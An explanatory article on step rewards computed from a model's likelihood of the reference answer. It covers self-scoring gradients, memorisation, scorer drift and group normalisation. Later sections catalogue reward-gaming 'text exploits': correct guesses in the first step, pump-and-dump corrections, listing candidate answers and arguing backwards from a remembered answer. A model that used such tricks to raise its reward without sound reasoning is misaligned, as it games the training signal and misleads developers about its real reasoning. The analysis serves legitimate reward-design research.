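# Bias and gaming when a model scores its own reasoning steps by answer likelihood

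## What is an answer-likelihood step reward?

An answer-likelihood step reward is a training signal for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It requires questions whose correct answers are already in the dataset. After each reasoning step, a model computes the probability of the correct answer, and the step's reward is the change in that probability, usually on a logarithmic scale. The reward is negative if the step made the correct answer less probable. Most of the published methods date from 2025 and 2026. Their developers present them as a cheap substitute for having humans or a second model mark each step.

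### Training a language model with rewards

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, where each token is an action. The policy writes a chain of reasoning and an answer, the training program gives the result a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward text more probable and low-reward text less probable.

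The usual reward for reasoning tasks is an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer matches the *reference answer* (the correct answer stored in the dataset) and 0 otherwise. The policy does not receive the reference answer while it reasons. Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several chains for the same question and applies *group normalisation* to their rewards, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If two chains out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct chain gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a chain then receives that chain's normalised reward.

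If all eight chains are wrong, their rewards are identical, the rescaled rewards are all zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine and found that a substantial share of groups ended this way, especially with smaller models. An outcome reward also cannot separate good steps from bad ones. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, another method for search agents, point out that a correct answer can follow useless searches, and that an early mistake can ruin a chain whose later steps are sound.

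A step reward scores each part of the chain separately, so someone has to decide where each step ends. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the policy to put a numbered heading over every step and gives no step reward to chains that break the format. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the chain after a roughly fixed number of tokens and moves each cut to the next line break. For search agents, the natural unit is a turn, which consists of some reasoning, a search query and the results.

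### How the scorer reads the reference answer

The *scorer* is the model that computes the probability of the reference answer. The training program gives it the question and the reasoning up to some point, followed by the formatting that normally introduces an answer and then the reference answer. In one pass, without having to generate any text, the scorer computes the probability of each token of the reference answer given everything before it. This is called *teacher forcing* because the scorer always continues from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones.

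Suppose the answer to a word problem is 72, and the scorer treats "7" and "2" as separate tokens. If it assigns probability 0.5 to "7" after the partial chain and 0.8 to "2" after that "7", the answer likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

When a chain is complete, *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and reads off the token probabilities. A partial chain has no answer to replace, so Wang, Dai and colleagues insert a short line to the effect that there is now enough information, close the reasoning and open the answer field. The resulting probability is for an answer given at that point, with no further reasoning.

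Written out, the answer log-likelihood after step *k* is

$$\ell_k = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the question, $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the steps so far, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the reference answer and *p* is the scorer's probability. The starting value $\ell_0$ is the same quantity with no reasoning at all. These logarithms are never positive, and zero would mean that the scorer is certain of the reference answer.

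Many methods divide $\ell_k$ by *n*, the length of the answer in tokens. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested both forms in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* and describe the difference as one of weighting, because questions with long answers produce larger rewards without the division. Group normalisation cancels *n* among chains for one question with one reference answer, since *n* is the same for all of them. The division still matters when a method adds another term to the reward before normalising, such as Li and colleagues' length penalty. It can also matter when a question has several acceptable answers of different lengths. Wang, Wang and colleagues take the best length-normalised score among them, while Xie and colleagues add up the probabilities of all valid answers.

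### The step gain

The *step gain* is the change in the answer log-likelihood across one step:

$$g_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$$

For example, the probability of the reference answer might start at 0.05 and rise to 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80 after the successive steps of a three-step chain. Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

| Point in the chain | Answer probability | Log-likelihood | Step gain |
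|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.05 | −3.00 | |
| After step 1 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.69 |
| After step 2 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| After step 3 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.69 |

The gains sum to 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16, because the probability rises 16-fold, from 0.05 to 0.80. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the first and third steps earn the same reward. Each doubles the probability, although the first adds five percentage points and the third adds 40. The logarithm therefore gives weight to changes among very small probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 earns 2.30 nats, but it would add only 0.0009 to a reward based on the raw probability.

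The sum comes out this way for any chain. Each intermediate score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$(\ell_1 - \ell_0) + (\ell_2 - \ell_1) + \dots + (\ell_K - \ell_{K-1}) = \ell_K - \ell_0$$

and only the last score and the first remain. Had the probabilities gone 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.80, the gains would have been 2.08, −1.39 and 2.08, again with a sum of 2.77. Merging two steps into one simply adds their gains, so where the program cuts the chain has no effect on the total.

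Chains for the same question, under the same scorer, also share the same $\ell_0$, so ranking them by total gain is the same as ranking them by final score. The separate gains change how much credit each token receives. If each token gets credit for its own step and all later ones, as is common, then tokens in the worked example get 2.77 in step 1, 2.08 in step 2 and 0.69 in step 3.

Plain gains have this property, but modifying them can easily remove it. Wang, Dai and colleagues allow a discount on later gains and also normalise each gain within the group. Subtracting a group average from every gain makes a chain's total depend on its number of steps. Li and colleagues, like Wang, Wang and colleagues, reward only steps that raise the score above its previous maximum, which removes the negative rewards.

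Xie and colleagues also use the additive property to argue that their step rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They rely on an older result that *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds the change in some score of the current state to the reward, does not alter which behaviour is best as long as the final score is the same for every chain. They meet this condition by setting the final score to zero. In the worked example, the third gain would then be 0.92. The total would be 3.00 for every chain on that question, good or bad, so only the outcome reward would distinguish them. Without this reset, the gains favour chains with a higher final answer likelihood, which adds a second objective to correctness even though the formula for a single step looks the same.

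Papers often call the step gain "information gain". In information theory, that term means an average reduction in uncertainty over all possible answers, but the step gain is calculated for one answer and can be negative. *IG-Search* (2026), a method that compares the answer's likelihood under retrieved documents with its likelihood under random ones, acknowledges this difference in a footnote and keeps the name for its intuitive meaning.

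### Why researchers use it

The first attraction of a likelihood is that it needs no verifier, a program or model that judges whether a generated answer is right. Rules can check a number or run code, but Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can write adequate rules for free-form answers, and that a trained verifier needs extensive annotation and often performs poorly. A likelihood requires only the text of the reference answer, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues could apply it to written proofs and other long answers as well as short mathematical ones. The advantage is smaller for step rewards, because the methods of Xie and colleagues, Li and colleagues and both Wang groups all keep an outcome reward alongside the gains, which still requires checking the final answer.

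The saving on step labels is larger. The established way to rate steps is a *process reward model*, a separate model that learns to score partial solutions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains its model to predict the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the steps so far, using a limited number of sampled continuations. *PRInTS* (2025), a reward model for information-seeking agents, likewise scores a step by sampling many continuations from before and after it and comparing their average accuracy. Generating those continuations takes a lot of compute. Scoring an answer by teacher forcing takes a single pass, and Wang, Dai and colleagues score every turn in one pass by attaching a copy of the answer for each turn and limiting what each copy can use. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who score every step separately in small batches, measured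 7.17% more training time in a short test on a 3-billion-parameter model.

Answer likelihood takes less compute than sampling continuations, but it measures something slightly different. Sampled continuations estimate how often the policy succeeds if it carries on, while answer likelihood estimates how probable the answer is if the policy stops now. A good plan in the first step could raise the success rate a lot but barely change the answer likelihood. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the two measures on 225 partial chains from 84 school-level mathematics problems, with 32 continuations for each chain. The rank correlation was 0.62, against 0.25 for the position of the step in the chain. Answer likelihood is therefore a useful proxy, but it could still be wrong for many individual steps.

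### One score for the chain or one for each prefix

Several methods compute the likelihood only once, after the complete chain. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the policy's reasoning, replaces its final answer with the reference answer, and uses the reference answer's log-likelihood under the current policy as the reward for the whole response. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that without the logarithm, such a score equals the average outcome reward the policy would receive if it answered many times from the same reasoning and only exact matches counted. It is a smoother version of the outcome reward.

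Every prefix (the question plus the first *k* steps) gets a score, and a step's gain is the change in score when that step is added. Gains can be very uneven. Li and colleagues report that most steps in their chains made little or no progress towards the correct answer, and that only 4% had a gain above 0.5.

It is less clear whether the finer signal trains better models. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over four text benchmarks. Rewarding whole-chain likelihood reached 60.5%, barely above the 60.1% before training. A reward from prefix scores reached 63.0%, and an ordinary outcome reward 63.9%. They interpreted the gap between the two likelihood rewards as evidence that it helps to locate progress within the chain. But all the reasoning tokens of a chain shared one total, equal to the highest score reached at any point minus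 the starting score, so the experiment compared a chain's best score with its last one. A more direct test included the outcome reward. Accuracy averaged 64.4% when the same total was spread over individual steps and 64.9% when it was not. Each result comes from a single run, and the last gap is too small to show which version is better.

### Choosing the scorer

Everything so far applies to any scorer, but the scores depend on which model is used. *GeneralThinker*, Yu and colleagues and both Wang groups use the current policy, which is called *self-scoring* and avoids keeping a second model in memory. *IG-Search* uses the version of the policy that wrote the chains. Xie and colleagues use a copy of the policy, reasoning that it stays close enough to the policy that whatever raises the copy's confidence also helps the policy. A *separate scorer*, such as a model from another family, lacks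 this closeness and needs its own memory.

The scorer's weights can be fixed or change during training. A *frozen scorer* keeps the same weights throughout, a *lagged scorer* follows the policy with a delay, and under self-scoring the weights change with every update. When the weights change, the score of identical text can change too, which is called *scorer drift*. For example, if an update moves the answer probability after some partial chain from 0.40 to 0.50, the log-likelihood rises by 0.22 nats although the text is the same. Drift also affects the shaping argument, because the guarantee assumes a fixed scoring function. *Length Value Model* (2026), which applies the same kind of shaping to response length, notes that the guarantee no longer applies directly once that function is updated with the policy. Xie and colleagues, who also tried refreshing their copy periodically, maintain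 that each refresh only shifts the baseline, though they did see small shifts in the measured returns until training settled again.

A single reward can mix two sets of weights. *RLP* (2025), which rewards reasoning for helping to predict the next token of ordinary text, takes the likelihood with reasoning from the current policy and the likelihood without it from a moving-average copy of that policy. Empty reasoning could then earn a nonzero reward only because the two models differ.

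In the methods described here, the scorer receives the question along with the reasoning. This is why the worked example can start at 0.05, the likelihood the scorer gives the answer from the question alone. A capable scorer may also use the question to fill in steps that the chain left out. A scorer that received only the reasoning would have to recover the answer from that text, so its score would depend less on what it can work out for itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues do something similar for questions about images. They score the reference answer once with the real image and once with a blank one, and shrink the reward when the two likelihoods are close. If they are equal, the reward falls to about 38% of its value. The wording of the question stays in place both times, so an answer that the scorer can guess from the wording alone gets about the same likelihood with either image.

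## What goes wrong when the trained model is also the scorer?

When a model scores its own reasoning, the same weights write the reasoning and compute the probability of the reference answer. An update can therefore raise the reward by making high-scoring chains of reasoning more common, or by raising the scores of chains the model would have written anyway. These two effects appear as separate terms in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights.

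### The two terms of the gradient

The derivation is simplest for a reward on the complete chain. Let *θ* stand for the policy's weights, *z* for a chain and *a* for the reference answer. The average log-probability reward on one question is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

The weights affect both factors: the probability that the policy writes the chain, and the score that the chain then gets. The product rule gives one term for each factor. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, both terms become averages over chains that the policy samples:

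$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z)\big]$$

The average on the left, the *chain term*, is ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes each sampled chain more or less probable according to its score. The average on the right, the *answer term*, is a supervised loss that trains the model to emit the reference answer after the question and the chain. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derived this gradient for their method JEPO and noted that it reduces to supervised fine-tuning when there is no chain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues proved that the same split holds for any reward that depends on the policy's own weights.

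Training programs usually subtract a baseline from the score in the chain term, such as the average score of the other chains for the same question. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all chains sum to one and the baseline's contribution therefore averages to zero. The answer term has no baseline. If eight chains for a question all get the same score, the chain term is zero, but the answer term still trains the model to produce the reference answer after each of them.

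For step gains, the answer term has an extra part, $-\nabla \ell_0$. The total gain of a chain is $\ell_K - \ell_0$, and both scores depend on the weights, so the answer term is the average of $\nabla \ell_K - \nabla \ell_0$. Following it would make the reference answer more probable after the reasoning and less probable before it. If the starting probability fell from 0.05 to 0.01 while the final one stayed at 0.80, the total gain would rise from 2.77 to 4.38 nats, even though the chain would be the same and the policy would be no more likely to answer correctly after it.

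### A memorised answer

A small example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose the policy writes one of two chains for a question, each half the time. One chain is sound and gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8. The other is filler, a few remarks about the need to think carefully, and gives it 0.2. Three quantities can change: the chance *q* of writing the sound chain, the answer probability $p_s$ after the sound chain, and the answer probability $p_f$ after the filler. The average log-probability reward is

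$$J = q \log p_s + (1 - q)\log p_f$$

The table gives the initial push on each quantity, calculated as the derivative of the average reward with respect to that quantity's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Quantity | Log-probability reward | Log-probability reward, chain term only | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing the sound chain | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Answer probability after the sound chain | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
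| Answer probability after the filler | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |

With the full gradient of the log-probability reward, the largest push is towards giving the reference answer after the filler. The answer term raises a chain's answer log-odds in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the reference answer after that chain, so it is strongest where the chain supports the answer least. A real model does not store the answer log-odds for each chain separately, so learning to give the answer after one piece of filler will probably make it more likely after other chains too.

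If this continues until the model has memorised the answer, the two chains end up with the same score.

| Stage | After the sound chain | After the filler | Average log reward | Lead of the sound chain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before memorisation | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| Partly memorised | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.47 |
| Fully memorised | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |

The average reward has risen by 0.69 nats, although the policy still writes the same two chains in the same proportions. The chain term is now zero, so any other pressure, even a weak one such as a small length penalty, can determine which chain the policy writes. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw chains shrink to a few tokens when they trained on long-form answers.

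The average step-gain reward would instead fall if the model could also give the memorised answer without reasoning. When the answer's probability before any reasoning is 0.05, the sound chain gains 2.77 nats in total and the filler gains 1.39. Once the probability is 0.8 both before reasoning and after either chain, both gains are zero. But the answer term trains the model to give the answer only after chains that the policy has sampled, so the starting probability may stay at 0.05. If it did, and the model learned to give the answer after any chain, both chains would get a reward of 2.77.

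Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* with a maths question about apples. The chain arrives at 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. The answer term of a log-probability reward still trains the model to emit "6" after that chain, and they hypothesise that this promotes poor reasoning. Their method, VeriFree, uses the answer probability as the reward instead of its logarithm. This multiplies the answer term by that probability, so bad chains have less weight.

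In the last column of the first table, the largest push is now towards writing the sound chain, so the policy has more chance to learn to reason before it memorises the answer. But the answer after the filler still gets the same push as the answer after the sound chain, because its probability is further from 1, which offsets its smaller weight (0.2 against 0.8). The protection is much stronger for very bad chains. At an answer probability of 0.01, the push on the answer is about a hundred times smaller than with the logarithm.

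Tang and colleagues varied the weight of the answer term. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, weights between 0 and 0.01 generally worked better than larger ones. They speculate that a large weight makes the model memorise the answer whatever the chain contains. On mathematical proofs, a weight of about 1 worked better, and without the answer term the likelihood of held-out proofs levelled off at a worse value. They explain this by saying that the chain for a proof is only an outline, so the model also has to learn to write out the proof. However, they judged the proofs only by likelihood, which the answer term raises directly, so the result does not show whether the reasoning improved.

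### What detaching the score removes

A training program can remove the answer term by treating the score as a constant when it computes the gradient, which is called a *stop-gradient* or *detaching* the score. Wang, Wang and colleagues detach the likelihoods behind their step rewards so that the scoring pass does not become a second, implicit supervised objective. In the example, detaching the score leaves the push of 0.35 towards the sound chain and removes the pushes on the answer. It also removes the direct incentive to lower the probability from which a step's gain is measured.

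Once the score is detached, the update is the gradient for a frozen scorer with the current weights, not the gradient of *J*, although the updated weights score the next batch. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) proves that an idealised version of reward-weighted training never lowers the average reward, but the proof assumes a reward that does not change with the policy. Suppose an update raises the chance of the sound chain from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the old scorer, the average answer probability rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the same update lowers the answer probability after the sound chain from 0.8 to 0.6, the average under the new scorer is 0.44.

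Shared weights make such changes possible even when the update contains only the chain term. The layers that produce the reasoning tokens also produce the answer probabilities, and nothing in the chain term keeps those probabilities fixed. Updates on other questions can change them too. This drift has no particular direction, so it could raise or lower the score of any given chain.

An outcome reward moves the scorer in a more predictable way. When the policy samples a correct answer, the reward reinforces the answer tokens as well as the chain. Zhou and colleagues show that when only one answer string counts as correct, an outcome reward's average gradient equals the full gradient of a probability reward. In the example, its average pushes are therefore those in the last column of the first table, including 0.08 on the answer after the filler. If a method detaches its step scores but adds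 an outcome reward, its gradient again includes an answer term.

An outcome reward makes the rewarded answer more probable whichever model computes the step scores. When the trained model is also the scorer, that higher probability also raises the step reward for filler in the next batch, which would not happen with a frozen scorer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues combine their detached step reward with an outcome reward and a supervised loss. The outcome reward applies to every token of the response, and the supervised loss trains the policy on its own well-formatted, correct responses. The weights are 1 for the outcome reward, 0.01 for the step reward and 0.001 for the supervised loss. They chose these weights by monitoring the size of each gradient and balancing the updates, so the weights alone do not show which term changes the scorer most.

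Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran an experiment that changed little besides the scorer. They suspected that chains were shrinking because the initial model was unused to giving a long answer after a chain. At the start of training, the correct answer was more probable directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning. They collected chains from the initial model and trained it on the answers that followed, leaving the chain tokens out of the loss. They then started reinforcement learning from this model.

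The chains still became shorter, but they mostly settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. Training on answers alone had changed which chains the same kind of reward later reinforced. The likelihood of the answers stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned without any chain, so the longer chains brought no measurable benefit. The test used one 3-billion-parameter model with proofs as the answers, a setting very different from short answers and step rewards.

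### Which shifts group normalisation cancels

Scorer drift affects training only if it changes how chains compare with one another. Under self-scoring, the same weights score all chains in a group, so a group never mixes old and new scores. Group normalisation cancels any change that adds the same amount to every log-likelihood in the group or multiplies them all by the same positive factor.

The table follows four chains for one question, with the filler as chain D.

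| Chain | Score | Normalised | All scores up by 0.3 | Normalised | Only D up by 1.4 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 1.34 | −0.1 | 1.34 | −0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | −0.8 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.39 |
| C | −1.2 | −0.45 | −0.9 | −0.45 | −1.2 | −1.43 |
| D (filler) | −1.6 | −1.34 | −1.3 | −1.34 | −0.2 | 1.17 |

The shared rise of 0.3 does not change the normalised rewards. When only D's score rises, D goes from the worst chain in the group to the best, and the other chains lose reward even though their own scores have not changed. B falls from above average to below average, so training would make it less probable.

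Even if memorisation raises the log-odds of the reference answer equally after every chain, it raises low scores more than high ones, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero. Suppose training adds 2 to the log-odds after every chain. The answer's probability after the sound chain goes from 0.80 to 0.97, a rise of 0.19 nats in log-probability, while its probability after the filler goes from 0.20 to 0.65, a rise of 1.18 nats. The sound chain still ranks first, but its lead falls from 1.39 to 0.40 nats.

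Group normalisation then hides the shrinking lead. With only two chains, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1 however small the gap is, apart from the effect of the tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With more chains, small differences unrelated to soundness, such as the wording of the last line, make up more of the remaining spread, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to full size. VeriFree's baseline only subtracts the other chains' average score, so its chain term shrinks as the scores converge.

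Step rewards that count only improvements can also lose the cancellation. Under Wang, Wang and colleagues' rule, a chain that never passes its starting score earns zero. Take three chains with a starting score of −3.0 whose best scores after any step are −2.8, −2.5 and −1.0. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. If drift raises only the starting score, to −2.0, the rewards become 0, 0 and 1.0, and the difference between the two weaker chains disappears. Without the floor at zero, the rewards would have been −0.8, −0.5 and 1.0, which normalise to the same values as the original rewards.

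### The case for self-scoring

Supporters of self-scoring can reply that the score should change with the policy, because the policy's own success is what training is meant to improve. Zhou and colleagues give the clearest version of the argument, which starts from the link between answer probability and exact-match reward. If *y* is an answer that the policy samples after a chain, the expected reward is

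$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = a] = p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

because every other answer contributes zero. VeriFree therefore has the same objective as an exact-match outcome reward, but it calculates the average over answers instead of sampling one. After a chain with an answer probability of 0.8, a single sampled answer would give a reward with a variance of 0.16, while the calculated probability has none. They prove that the variance of the gradient can only fall or stay the same.

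This equality depends on using the current policy as the scorer. Another model's probability would estimate how often that model succeeds after reading the policy's chain. If a stronger model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 but the policy would answer correctly only 30% of the time, the score would overstate the policy's success rate by 0.6. On this view, the rise in the filler's score in the memorisation example is also accurate, because the policy answers that training question correctly 80% of the time after the filler.

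The results give this argument some support. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 questions and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when trained with a separate verifier model. The two smaller models scored within 0.5 points of the verifier baseline. A model trained without mathematics questions also improved on mathematics benchmarks, which memorised answers could not explain.

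They also report a correlation of 0.82 between MMLU-Pro accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer over the course of training. This is weaker evidence, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are barely related on a given question. None of these tests examined whether the reasoning chains were sound.

In JEPO, Tang and colleagues derive self-scoring differently, by treating the reasoning chain as a *latent variable*, an unobserved step between the question and the answer. Their target is the log-probability that the policy reaches the reference answer by any chain, $\log \mathbb{E}_z[p_\theta(a \mid x, z)]$. For a single question, raising this is the same as raising the exact-match success rate, because the logarithm preserves order.

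The gradient of this target is hard to estimate from samples without bias, so the simplest form of JEPO instead maximises the average of the logarithms, which is the *J* defined earlier. By Jensen's inequality, *J* cannot exceed the target. In the example before memorisation, the target is log 0.5 = −0.69 and *J* is −0.92. A second version, which takes the logarithm after averaging over several chains, comes closer to the target. On MATH, it matched the test performance of reinforcement learning with an answer-checking program, although the same program was also used to score the test.

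Answer probability equals success only when a single string counts as correct, but a fraction such as 8/5 can also be written as 1.6. A policy that writes "1.6" 75% of the time and "8/5" 5% of the time is right 80% of the time, but it scores 0.05 if the dataset contains "8/5". Training could raise that score to 0.75 just by changing the preferred format. Conversely, on a dataset of harder mathematics problems, Tang and colleagues found that training with the checking program raised accuracy on held-out questions but did not make the reference answers more probable.

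Adding up the probabilities of all correct strings would solve this, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them takes a lot of computation when it is possible at all. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimate that needs less computation: score one correct string at random and multiply by the number of correct strings. With five correct strings and a true success rate of 0.8, the variance of this estimate can be as high as 2.56, against 0.16 for sampling an answer and checking it. Sampling has the lower worst-case variance whenever the success rate is at least one divided by the number of correct strings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues therefore sample and check answers, though their objective is still the policy's own probability of being correct.

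The practical effect may be small when answers are short. In the VeriFree experiments, adding equivalent forms of the answers to a mathematics dataset improved the results only slightly.

### Success and soundness

The argument for self-scoring is correct that the answer probability is an unbiased measure of how often the current policy would give the reference answer, in the dataset's exact wording, after a given chain. The log-probability ranks chains for the same question in the same order as the probability does, but its average is lower than the logarithm of the average success rate unless all chains score the same.

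Soundness is a different property, which the same objective cannot always detect. Compare two policies on the training question from the example. One always writes the sound chain and gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8. The other writes filler half the time, but it has memorised the answer and gives it a probability of 0.8 after either the sound chain or the filler. Both policies have an average probability of 0.8 and an average log-probability of −0.22, so VeriFree and JEPO assign them the same value. An exact-match outcome reward does too, so this problem is not unique to self-scoring.

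The two policies would differ on a new question, where the memorised answer is useless. Before memorisation, the sound chain earned a higher reward than the filler because the policy needed sound reasoning to reach the answer. Repeated training on the same questions can remove that need, and self-scoring then stops tracking soundness.

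## How can a step raise the answer's probability without sound reasoning?

Reasoning that works out the reference answer raises that answer's probability. Text that merely mentions the answer also raises it, because language models readily repeat text already in their context. A *text exploit* is writing that raises the answer likelihood without being sound reasoning. Unlike memorisation inside the scorer, which requires its weights to change, a text exploit can also work on a scorer with fixed weights.

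### Four text exploits

The table compares four chains for the same question, using invented numbers. In this example, the scorer gives an answer a probability of 0.80 once the chain has stated it. If the chain names several candidates, the scorer splits the 0.80 evenly among them.

| Chain | Answer probability at the start and after each step | Step gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation, then a restatement | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.84 | 0.69, 1.39, 0.69, 0.05 |
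| Correct guess in the first step | 0.05, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 2.77, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four candidates, then a choice | 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 | 1.39, 0, 0, 1.39 |
| Confused work, then a remembered answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0, 2.77, 0 |

If the chain opens with a correct guess, such as "The answer is probably 72, so let us check", the first step receives nearly all of the gain. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the later steps can add at most 0.22 nats in total. A careful proof in those steps would earn about as little as padding, so the step reward does not train the policy to prefer the proof.

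A wrong guess can shift credit to the step that corrects it. Suppose the guess lowers the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.01, a loss of 1.61 nats, and the correction raises it to 0.80, a gain of 4.38 nats. The total is still 2.77 nats. But a method that counted only the gains would give a reward of 4.38 nats for making the mistake and fixing it, compared with 2.77 for never making it. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this "pump-and-dump". Their rule rewards only increases above the previous highest score, which brings the reward back to 2.77 nats.

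Restating an answer gets little reward under a plain step gain, because the step that first stated it has already received most of the credit. Other step rewards are easier to exploit this way. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which trains small reasoning models, gave +1 for every sentence that a checking model judged faithful to the source text and −1 for every other sentence. The trained model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the developers introduced a penalty for them.

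*OPERA* (2026) rewards reflective steps that raise the log-probability of a reference response. It counts these steps and ignores the size of each rise, to keep the policy from exploiting random fluctuations in the score. But a restatement that adds 0.05 nats counts as much as a step that adds 2.77, if both contain one of the required reflection words. *OPERA* also rescales the total to limit the benefit of long, redundant chains.

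A restatement can still produce a large gain if it changes the form of the answer. Suppose a chain derives 1.6 and the dataset's reference answer is 8/5. That answer might have a probability of 0.05 before the chain adds "which is 8/5" and 0.75 afterwards. The remark raises the answer's log-probability by 2.71 nats, although the earlier steps solved the problem.

In the third row of the table, the chain lists four candidate answers, and the reference answer gets a quarter of the 0.80 probability. This is four times its starting probability and earns half of the total gain, even though the policy may not know which candidate is right. Steps that discuss the candidates without deciding between them earn nothing. Listing candidates earns a reward as long as the list includes the reference answer and each candidate's share exceeds the starting probability, which here allows up to 15 candidates.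 Under a best-so-far reward, the policy could also name candidates one after another without penalty.

A policy that remembers or suspects the answer can also argue backwards, choosing steps because they lead to that answer. The step that makes the answer recognisable gets the credit. In the last row, the first two steps are confused and earn nothing, the third states the remembered answer and earns 2.77 nats, and the fourth justifies it afterwards and earns nothing. The policy could also reveal the answer gradually, for example by remarking that the total should be a little over 70 and then that it should be a multiple of 12. The gains might then match those of a sound derivation, and the scores alone would not be enough to tell the two apart.

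A sound chain can also get most of its gain from one step. Setting up 24 × 3 may barely raise the probability of the answer, 72, while writing down the product raises it a lot. So a large gain on the step that states the answer doesn't prove an exploit.

### Where a correct guess comes from

The policy does not see the reference answer while it reasons, but it may know the answer from its earlier training. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, using a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with an outcome reward. They made it give a final answer without reasoning and collected its top 64 candidates with beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark.

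One of the four benchmarks was the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A list of 64 random numbers would contain the correct answer only 6.4% of the time, so the model was clearly using some knowledge of the problems. But a policy that writes down one guess will succeed much less often than one that lists 64.

*Dr. Free* (2026) trains a model to write questions for search agents. It rewards each question by how much the full evidence raises the answer's likelihood compared with a shortcut, such as answering without any documents. A question therefore gets little reward if the scoring model can already answer it from prior knowledge. The same subtraction would not help rank chains written for one question, because they all have the same starting score.

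When a question has few possible answers, random guessing can produce the right one. If eight chains each pick one of four options at random, at least one is right 90% of the time. With a thousand equally likely answers, at least one is right 0.8% of the time.

Repeated training on the same questions can teach the policy an answer that it first guessed by luck. The reward is higher for the right guess, so the update makes the text of that chain more probable. When the question comes up again, the policy is more likely to open with the right answer. This can happen even if the reference answer never appears in the policy's input and no gradient flows through the score.

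### What a blind guess earns

Whether guessing increases the average reward depends on the reward's scale. Suppose a question has four options. The chain can hedge, which leaves the scorer's probabilities in line with the policy's knowledge, or commit to one option, which gives that option a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01.

| What the policy knows | What the chain does | Expected probability reward | Expected log-probability reward |
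|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 25% for each option | Hedges | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Nothing: 25% for each option | Commits | 0.25 | −3.46 |
| One option is 40% likely, the others 20% | Hedges | 0.28 | −1.33 |
| One option is 40% likely, the others 20% | Commits to the likeliest | 0.39 | −2.78 |
| One option is 70% likely, the others 10% | Hedges | 0.52 | −0.94 |
| One option is 70% likely, the others 10% | Commits to the likeliest | 0.68 | −1.40 |

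If the model doesn't know the answer, committing to one option gives an expected probability of 0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.25, the same as hedging. The expected log-probability is 0.25 × log 0.97 + 0.75 × log 0.01 = −3.46, far below the −1.39 for hedging. A log reward therefore penalizes blind guessing, while a probability reward is neutral.

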